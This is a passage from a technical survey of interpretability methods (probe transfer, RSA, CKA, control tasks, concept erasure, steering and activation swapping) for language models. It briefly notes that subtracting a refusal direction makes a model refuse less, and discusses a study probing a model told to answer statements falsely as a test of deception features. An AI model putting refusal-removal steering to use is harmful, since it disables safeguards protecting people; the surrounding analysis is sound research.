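Researchers also compare probe directions without testing the probes, usually by their cosine. In the Spectrum paper, the cosine predicted transfer poorly. It was close to zero for most pairs of contexts, which would normally suggest unrelated directions, but these pairs included definitional and empirical truth, between which probes transferred almost perfectly. The hidden states have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all of their variation lies along about a hundred directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the cosine,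 so two probes can give similar scores even when their cosine is close to zero.

Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probe directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test context, which records how much they vary along each direction. Suppose $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem almost opposed. But if the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 0.01, the Mahalanobis cosine is

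$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 9}{9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9} = \frac{8.91}{9.09} \approx 0.98$$

The two probes will rank almost every item in the same order, because the number on which they disagree barely varies.

Across pairs of contexts, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On several kinds of simulated data, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine sometimes explained as little as 1%.

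The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the close fit. A probe fitted to the test context separates that context's positive and negative examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will also have a high AUROC. The measure can't predict transfer to an unlabelled context, because calculating it requires a probe fitted with labels from that context. With those labels, the researcher could measure the AUROC directly.

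The ordinary cosine between two probe directions is an imperfect guide to whether a probe will transfer. In 2025, Azizian and colleagues reported that truth directions from different tasks are nearly at right angles, but that the cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer. Noël found a cosine of 0.37 between directions for detecting evaluations, which doesn't show that a probe from one framing would fail in another. Transfer depends on whether the directions differ along the dimensions in which the hidden states vary.

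## Comparing the arrangement of hidden states with similarity measures

Similarity measures compare the overall arrangement of a model's hidden states for a set of items in one context with their arrangement for the same items in another. For example, a researcher might check whether requests with nearby hidden states when phrased as orders also have nearby hidden states when phrased as stories. Unlike a transfer test, which follows one concept along one direction, these measures don't need labels.

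### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares two hidden states $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$. It ignores length, so doubling every number in a hidden state changes nothing. But it is sensitive to anything that all the hidden states have in common. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If both gain a third number, 10, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises to 100/101, or 0.99. Hidden states in language models often share large components like this, so a cosine of 0.99 between an order and its story version may mean very little. Researchers can subtract the average hidden state first, or check what cosine two unrelated requests get.

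### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares distances between items:

1. Collect hidden states for the same $n$ items in both contexts.
2. In each context, measure the distance between every two items, which gives $m = n(n-1)/2$ distances.
3. Rank the distances in each context from smallest to largest.
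4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If no distances are tied, the correlation is

$$\text{RSA} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k \delta_k^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$. Four requests form six pairs:

| Pair of requests | Rank as questions | Rank as stories |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a house, forge banknotes | 1 | 2 |
| Open one's own door, print stage money | 2 | 1 |
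| Break into a house, open one's own door | 3 | 3 |
| Forge banknotes, print stage money | 4 | 4 |
| Break into a house, print stage money | 5 | 6 |
| Open one's own door, forge banknotes | 6 | 5 |

Four ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/210 \approx 0.89$.

When RSA uses ordinary straight-line distance, its result stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances. Shifting all the hidden states together, rotating them, mirroring them or enlarging the whole arrangement therefore has no effect. With other distances, different changes have no effect. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses one minus the correlation between two hidden states' numbers. Changing only a hidden state's length does not affect this distance, but shifting all the hidden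 states together can.

### Linear centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses dot products instead of distances:

1. In each context, subtract the average hidden state from every hidden state.
2. Calculate the dot product of every item with every item, including itself. This gives an $n \times n$ table for each context, $K$ and $L$.
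3. Compare the tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of dot products, and it runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA with straight-line distances, it ignores shifts, rotations, mirroring and overall size, but it gives the most weight to the directions along which the hidden states vary most. With few items, this formula gives scores that are too high. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses a corrected version that leaves out each item's dot product with itself.

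### When similarity and probe transfer disagree

Similarity can be perfect while a probe fails completely, and the reverse can also happen. In the table below, the first number in each hidden state encodes harm, and a probe uses it as its score. The orders differ only in harm, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Request | Order | Story, harm reversed | Story, setting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a house | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 3) |
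| Open one's own door | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Forge banknotes | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, −3) |
| Print stage money | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −3) |

Reversing the sign of harm leaves every distance unchanged. Two harmful requests are still 0 apart, and a harmful request is still 2 away from a harmless one. The dot products don't change either, because the two minus signs cancel. RSA and CKA therefore both equal 1, but the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If the stories encoded harm in a third number instead, RSA and CKA would still equal 1, but the probe's AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance.

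RSA and CKA are built to ignore such changes. This is sensible when comparing two models whose hidden states have unrelated coordinates, but harder to justify within one model. The model's later layers apply the same weights to orders and stories, so a reversed direction could affect its output even though the arrangement is the same.

In the last column, the second number marks whether a story has a medieval or a modern setting. The probe still classifies every request correctly, but two harmful stories with different settings are 6 apart, while a harmful story and its harmless partner are 2 apart. RSA falls to 0 (tied distances share a rank), and CKA falls to $16/(4 \times 36.2) \approx 0.11$. The scores fall because the settings differ between stories. If every story had the same setting, all the hidden states would shift together and both scores would stay at 1.

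### One model in several contexts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used RSA to test whether a model arranges concepts in the same way across contexts. They gave Llama-3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the word that matched each one, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The context was a list of 1 to 120 other descriptions, each paired with its word, that came before the description in the prompt.

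The arrangement after one example had a correlation of 0.800 with the arrangement after 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.970. Accuracy rose from 79.51% to 89.45% over the same range. Across the different numbers of examples, accuracy and similarity to the 120-example arrangement had a correlation of 0.976. Adding examples could improve accuracy and stability separately, so this doesn't show that a more stable arrangement makes the model more accurate.

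Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a context-independent structure of concepts. Their result supports this for one task in one format, where only the examples changed. Turning an order into a story is a larger change than changing the examples. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Hu and colleagues studied how a change of context moves the hidden states of individual words. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that asked about, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured each word's movement by subtracting its hidden state in the neutral template from its hidden state in another template. Words moved in different directions, and no single principal component explained more than about 15%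 of the variation in these directions.

They take this as evidence against treating concepts as fixed vectors. But principal components describe variation around the average, so the 15% leaves out the movement the words share, which was substantial. Judging by the spread they report, the typical angle between a word's movement and the average direction was roughly 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost 90 degrees apart. Each template therefore seems to move words in a broadly similar direction, with a substantial adjustment for each word. CKA is unaffected by movement that is identical for every word, but it is affected by the individual adjustments.

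The adjustments for more concrete words were closer in direction to the average, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and distance from the average. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations are modest, so most of the differences between words remain unexplained.

Hu and colleagues' other main finding is that, across 23 base models given the same context, CKA between layers at the same relative depth was above 0.7 for most model pairs. Scrambling the contexts lowered it. This is good evidence that different models organise concepts similarly, but it doesn't show that any one model keeps its organisation when the context changes.

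### Logic problems that cluster by format

The most dramatic evidence of inconsistency comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They wrote the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions and an adjacency matrix, and averaged the hidden states of Qwen3-32B over each prompt. They then measured how tightly the problems clustered by format, using the silhouette score:

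$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For each prompt, $a$ is its average distance to other prompts in the same format, and $b$ is its average distance to prompts in the nearest other format. The score is close to 1 if the formats form tight, separate clusters, and close to 0 if they overlap. At the final layer it was 0.93, so $a$ was typically about 7% of $b$. Differences between formats accounted for 96.8% of the variance.

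Yang and colleagues argue that a model with a format-independent notion of a logic circuit would place equivalent problems close together, so their clusters would overlap. But the clusters needn't overlap, because a large shift shared by all the problems in a format would separate them without changing the arrangement inside each one. As in the toy examples, a probe could still transfer perfectly between formats if the shifts were at right angles to the probe's direction. The remaining 3.2% of the variance may be enough to encode the logic.

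The score was already 0.94 at layer 0, where the averages reflect little more than vocabulary, and a matrix of zeros and ones has a very different vocabulary from an English paragraph. In the ParaRel study, representations of factual prompts had similarly clustered by template instead of by subject. One could test for a shared encoding of the circuits by subtracting each format's average hidden state before comparing the arrangements, or by checking whether probes transfer.

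Yang and colleagues connect the clusters to the model's accuracy, which ranged from 100% for Boolean expressions to 12.5% for a trace of signal values. But the formats that the model handled well also formed separate clusters, so separation alone can't explain the failures. Some of the worst formats may also have been unfair tests. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-chat both scored exactly 21.25% on two of them, a list of constraints and a partial truth table, possibly because these prompts left out something needed to solve the problem and both models gave the same default answer.

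### Similar models and cooperation

If similarity measures capture something that matters, they should help predict behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 23 open-weight models play cooperative games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. They separately calculated CKA for each pair from the models' hidden states on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, averaging it over all combinations of layers.

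More similar pairs did better in all four games. The table shows the estimated change in the outcome if CKA rose from 0 to 1:

| Game | What the models had to do | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Guess the partner's secret word from a one-word hint | +88.2% |
| Public good | Contribute money to a pot that grows and is shared equally | +34.8% |
| Divide a dollar | Claim shares of a dollar that add up to no more than a dollar | +29.9% |
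| Beauty contest | Choose a number close to two thirds of the pair's average | +4.5% |

The real pairs ranged only from 0.106 to 0.92, so the effects within the data were somewhat smaller. For word guessing, the increase from the least to the most similar pair was 66.2%.

Similar pairs also produced less varied writing. When two models brainstormed together and then wrote haiku, a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.8. Writing quality showed no clear trend.

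Other differences between the models could explain these results, so Potter and colleagues controlled for whether the two models in a pair were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) or differed in size. Similarity still significantly predicted cooperation, but moving from the least to the most similar pair raised the outcome by only 0.06 standard deviations. This figure may understate the effect if they calculated the standard deviation across all the games together, since the games use very different scales. In the beauty contest, similarity was no longer significant once they controlled for how far apart the models' chosen numbers were.

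Similarity in the early layers had the strongest association with both cooperation and novelty, which Potter and colleagues attribute to shared vocabulary and basic meanings. This makes sense for word guessing, where it helps if both models associate the same hint with the same word. It is less clear why shared vocabulary and meanings should help two models share a dollar. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that CKA captures only limited aspects of hidden states and cannot be used to identify which features drive the effect.

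Xu and colleagues found that models whose arrangement of concepts was closer to Llama-3-70B's tended to do better on language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.831. This may simply be because larger and better trained models score higher on both similarity and the tests. None of these results shows that a model whose hidden states keep the same arrangement across contexts will also give consistent answers across them.

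### What a high score reflects

A high similarity score can come mostly from broad differences in topic. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models on ordinary web text and found an average RSA of about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences. They then gave weight only to pairs that were close neighbours in at least one model. In the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained 0.5% of the sentences, the score was about 0.10. The models were similar in placing a recipe far from a football report, but much less similar in which of two recipes they placed closer to a third. Part of the drop may be because distances within a neighbourhood are so similar that small errors can reorder them.

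This is a serious problem for tests of harm. The design described earlier has 200 scenarios, which form 19,900 pairs. Only 100 of these pairs, again about 0.5%, consist of a harmful scenario and its harmless partner. RSA over all the pairs could be very high even if the model distinguished harmful from harmless partners in orders but not in stories. The researcher should therefore compare the distances within matched pairs separately.

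Wu and Khosla also tested which changes to a sentence reduce similarity. They gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions:

| Alteration | RSA before | RSA after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Changing who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", had almost no effect on the score. Wu and Khosla averaged the hidden states over all tokens, which probably contributes to this because the two sentences contain the same words. A measure this insensitive to roles could easily miss the difference between robbing a neighbour and being robbed by one.

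### Controls

A similarity score needs a baseline, which researchers usually get by shuffling the items. They randomly reassign the items in one context many times, so that the burglary order might be matched with the stage-money story, and recalculate the score each time. If the score for the true matching isn't clearly higher than the scores for the shuffled ones, it is not evidence of a shared arrangement.

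The earlier RSA of 0.89 fails this test. Four items can be matched in 24 ways, and four of those, including the true one, give 0.89 or more. Swapping every harmful story with its harmless partner even gives a perfect 1. With more items, such coincidences become much rarer. Hu and colleagues use 200 shuffles and rescale the score so that 0 marks the top of the range expected by chance:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{observed} - \text{threshold})}{\text{maximum} - \text{threshold}}$$

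If the observed CKA is 0.70 and shuffling the items gives a CKA of 0.20 or more only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.63.

A similarity score higher than that of a full shuffle only shows that the two contexts have something in common, which could just be topic. For harm, a better control is to swap the harmful and harmless stories in a random half of the matched pairs. This keeps the topics matched but breaks the match in harm. If the score barely changes, it wasn't measuring harm.

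Shuffling also can't show whether similarity comes from superficial features of the text. When Wu and Khosla gave both models lists of made-up words, which had no meaning or sentence structure, RSA was still 0.31. Length or spelling might explain this. A researcher should compare the score for real requests with that for meaningless text of the same length.

Another check is to remove the directions along which the hidden states vary most and recalculate the score. In the toy example, the stories' setting dominates the hidden states, and removing it from both contexts returns RSA and CKA to 1. The researcher should find the dominant directions in the two contexts combined, because removing the largest direction from each context separately would delete the setting from the stories but the harm direction from the orders. They should also check that a harm probe still works after the removal.

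In the cooperation study, the least similar of the 276 pairs of models was two sizes of Gemma 3, with a CKA of 0.106. It would be surprising if two models from the same family organised meaning more differently than any other pair. A few directions with extremely large values could have lowered the score, and recomputing CKA without them would show whether they did.

Researchers should use several measures that are unaffected by different changes to the hidden states. Wu and Khosla repeated their tests with two methods that map one set of hidden states onto another. Procrustes analysis allows only rotation and mirroring, while linear predictivity allows any linear map. With both methods, scrambling word order again reduced similarity far more than paraphrasing did. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters little for two networks that solve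 a hard enough task with as few components as possible. But their theorems compare different networks and don't cover one model's hidden states in two contexts, where the reversed harm direction gives an RSA of 1 and an AUROC of 0.

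## Testing whether the model relies on what a probe reads

A probe can detect a concept accurately in every context even if the model doesn't use the concept. The probe may have memorised the labels, or it may be reading a property correlated with the concept or information that later layers ignore. Careful probing can expose memorisation and some correlated properties. Testing whether later layers use the information requires an intervention, though interventions can also mislead.

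### Probes that memorise the task

A probe with enough weights can memorise its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. The paper trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, each distinct word got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

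| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real tags, but the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

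A control task is a stricter check than the shuffled labels that Abdelwahab and colleagues used, which leave a probe nothing consistent to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe only has to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore better evidence of how much a probe can memorise than of how much the model encodes.

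A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore learn from labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by about 0.28 on average for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. If harmful requests are more common on some topics in a dataset, a researcher could similarly shuffle the labels within each topic.

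### Probes that read a correlated feature

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use features correlated with a concept even when the concept alone predicts the labels perfectly. Given enough time, common training methods converge to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and using a correlated feature can increase that distance.

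Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for harm and one for violent vocabulary:

| Request | Label | Hidden state (harm, violent words) | Score with $w = (1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stab a rival | Harmful | (1, 1) | +2 |
| Bake a cake | Harmless | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Empty a relative's bank account | Harmful | (3, −1) | +2 |
| Stage a sword fight for a play | Harmless | (−3, 1) | −2 |

A probe that uses only harm, with $w = (1, 0)$, classifies all four requests correctly, and the nearest requests are 1 away from its boundary. With $w = (1, 1)$, every request is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ away, so the training method selects this probe, which then makes mistakes on new requests. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might have the hidden state (−1, 3), which means harmless but full of violent words. The probe gives it a score of +2 and classifies it as harmful.

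The proof assumes that the concept and the correlated feature are stored in separate numbers, which should make probing easier than in a real model. It also requires the correlated feature to match the label only for the examples nearest the boundary. In the table, violent words don't predict harm across the whole dataset, so checking the overall correlation would not have revealed the problem.

### Information that later layers ignore

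*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on the first layer of its language model predicted how much of the task remained, explaining 95% of the variation. But changing the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" hardly changed the probe's output. The output probably reflected how far the movement shown in the images had progressed, regardless of the instruction.

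They then shifted the hidden states at that layer to raise the probe's estimate of the robot's progress by a fifth of the task. Probes on all the later layers gave the same readings as before, and the robot's actions remained far from those in the demonstration at that later point. The later layers seem to get their information about progress from somewhere else. This experiment tested one direction at one layer on five demonstrations, so it can't show that the model ignores progress altogether.

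### What each intervention tests

Interventions can test whether information is necessary or sufficient for an output. It is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if adding it produces the output.

| Intervention | Operation | Tests | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Remove the directions from which a probe could predict the concept | Necessity | Remove the same number of random directions |
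| Steering | Push hidden states along the concept's direction | Sufficiency | Push equally far in random directions |
| Swapping | Replace a hidden state with the one from a matched input | Sufficiency in one direction, necessity in the other | Swap between two inputs with the same label |

All three also need checks for general damage. A model can stop refusing burglary requests because it no longer represents harm, or because it can no longer write coherently. Researchers should therefore check that the model's output is still fluent and that it still does well on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or geography questions.

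### Three ways to erase a concept

To erase a single direction $\hat d$ of length 1, a researcher subtracts each hidden state's component along it:

$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Afterwards, every hidden state has the value 0 along $\hat d$. Methods of erasure differ mainly in how they choose what to remove:

- Iterative nullspace projection fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
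- Mean projection removes the line that joins the average hidden states of the two groups. With more than two labels, it removes one direction per label.
- LEACE rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the difference between the averages, and then reverses the rescaling. On the data used to fit it, this removes everything that a linear probe could use while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

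Applied to the four requests above, two of these methods give very different results:

| Request | Original | Probe's direction removed | Difference between averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stab a rival | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bake a cake | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Empty a relative's bank account | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Stage a sword fight | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

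A model might ignore harm and refuse whenever the number for violent words is positive. After one round of nullspace projection, it could no longer distinguish stabbing a rival from baking a cake. A researcher would see its refusals change and wrongly conclude that it had been using harm. The projection would also leave some information about harm, which still separates the other two requests. A second round would remove the direction (1, −1) and leave all four hidden states at (0, 0).

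Mean projection works perfectly here because violent words are equally common in harmful and harmless requests. If they were more common in harmful ones, the difference between the averages would also reflect violent wording, and mean projection would damage the model's representation of that wording too. Balanced test items are therefore as important for erasure as for probing.

Kumar and colleagues observed the same failure of nullspace projection in trained models. On four datasets, the method removed more of the information a classifier needed for its main task as the concept's correlation with that task increased, until the classifier was guessing. When they applied the method to classifiers that didn't use the concept, those classifiers became less accurate or even started to use the concept.

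### Amnesic probing and its revision

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues were among the first to use erasure to test what a language model relies on. They removed six linguistic properties, including grammatical ones, from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. They reasoned that if BERT used a property, removing it should make the predictions worse.

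Before anything was removed, BERT correctly predicted 94% of the words, which were visible in its input. Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech reduced this to 62%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it only to 90%. Removing information about phrase boundaries made no difference, although probes had detected them with 83–85% accuracy. Across the six properties, how well a probe could detect a property had almost no correlation with how much its removal reduced BERT's accuracy. This result became an influential argument against using probes to infer what a model uses, though six properties are too few to establish that how detectable a property is and how much the model uses it are unrelated.

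The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers and simply carried the information forward.

Some of the erasures were also very destructive. To remove each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, nullspace projection removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional hidden states. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. These results are hard to interpret because accuracy is so low in both cases.

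Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with all three methods. Each cell shows BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing random directions:

| Property removed | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
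| Grammatical relations | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Parts of speech, 45 categories | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Parts of speech, 12 categories | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, nullspace projection did less damage than removing random directions, so it provided no evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions and in every case did more damage than removing random ones.

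The revision supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the 2020 experiment, by 15 with mean projection and by 7 with LEACE. A figure for how much a model relies on a concept is hard to interpret without knowing the erasure method.

Averages can also hide large differences between cases. When mean projection removed information about the 12 broad parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but not at all on verbs.

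Both studies included a second control, which gives the correct labels back to the model after the erasure. If performance recovers, the missing property can explain the loss. With mean projection, accuracy recovered to nearly 97%, which is higher than BERT's original accuracy. But the control is rather easy to pass, because the labels and the extra training needed to use them help even an undamaged model, by three or four points in Elazar and colleagues' study.

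### Steering and effects the model never normally uses

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is usually a probe's direction. Refusal is the standard example. Adding a direction computed from refused and answered requests makes a model refuse more, and subtracting it makes it refuse less. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, treat consistent effects of this kind as evidence that a representation influences behaviour. But they caution that steering may change several features at once, or work through a pathway that doesn't normally produce the behaviour.

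Strong steering is especially likely to produce effects that don't occur outside the experiment. Suppose real requests have harm values between −1 and 1, and a later layer happens to trigger a refusal at values above 5. The model's refusals of real requests come from a separate detector for words such as "burglar". A researcher who adds 8 to the harm value will make the model refuse everything, including requests for cake recipes. This shows that a high enough harm value can cause a refusal in this model, but the harm value never causes one outside the experiment.

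Comparing the effect with that of random directions wouldn't reveal the problem, because random directions wouldn't trigger a refusal here. The researcher should instead keep $\alpha$ small enough for the hidden states to stay within the range that real inputs produce. An effect that appears only beyond that range is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

### Swapping hidden states between matched inputs

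Swapping avoids extreme values because both hidden states come from real inputs. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request and on its harmless partner, copies the hidden state at one layer and token from one run into the other, and lets the model continue. If copying from the harmful run makes the model refuse the harmless request, something in the copied state is sufficient to cause the refusal. If copying from the harmless run makes the model help with the harmful request, the model needed something in the replaced state to refuse.

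The copied state carries everything that differs between the two requests up to that token, not just harm. Closely matched pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. For a more specific test, the researcher can swap only the value along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde h_a = h_a + \big((h_b - h_a) \cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

Suppose the harmless state is (0, 1), the harmful one is (2, 4), and the probe reads only the first number. Swapping the whole state turns (0, 1) into (2, 4), while swapping only along the probe's direction turns it into (2, 1). If the first swap causes a refusal and the second doesn't, the model may be using a difference that the probe doesn't read.

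Random directions are a weak control for the narrow swap. Two matched hidden states usually differ very little along a random direction, so swapping along it changes almost nothing. A better control uses other directions along which the two states differ about as much as they do along the probe's direction. The researcher can also swap whole states between two harmful requests, which shouldn't stop the model from refusing.

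Even a narrow swap can create combinations that never occur naturally, such as a high value for harm in a request for a cake recipe. A successful swap also shows only where a difference matters, and Barez and colleagues point out that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

### A truth probe split into features

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of what the probe reads does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False", and read its hidden state at layer 20 just before it answered. They used an existing method for finding truth directions to get a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

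They then split the hidden states into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, with most of the weights at zero. Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and the weight $f_i$ measures how active it is. The probe's score splits up in the same way:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and once by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But the other 88 features in the probe's top 100 were not among the 100 that would shift the model's preference most.

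The next step was to remove groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each feature in the group. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model always still answered "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from incoherent output. Repeating the comparison on several samples gave these averages:

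| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction had a larger effect on the probe and a smaller effect on the answers than the features on both lists. They also made up more of the hidden state (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the change can't explain why they affected the answers less. But the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

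The title overstates this result. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so what the probe read did affect the model's answers. But the probe's largest weights were a poor guide to which features mattered. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by weight, worked much better, flipping 17.6% of answers with 16 features. The random control used individual features, so it would also be useful to compare the 18.1% with the effect of removing whole random directions.

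The flips lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features push the model towards the answer "True". The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones.

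The original accuracy of 40.3% also limits what the experiment can show about deception. The model had instructions to answer incorrectly, and a model that always followed them would have scored 0%. This model mostly answered "True" regardless of the statement. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly one model, layer and task, and that their results don't identify a general mechanism for deception.

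### Signals that can't be used to correct mistakes

Some researchers test reliance by trying to improve a model's answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because always guessing the more common type would have been right 66.7% of the time.

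Liu tried 29 versions of steering on up to 1,273 medical questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). As a positive control, Liu steered along a refusal direction, and this affected refusals, which suggests that the code worked. In the three versions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38–56% of the medical answers, but the new answers were no better overall.

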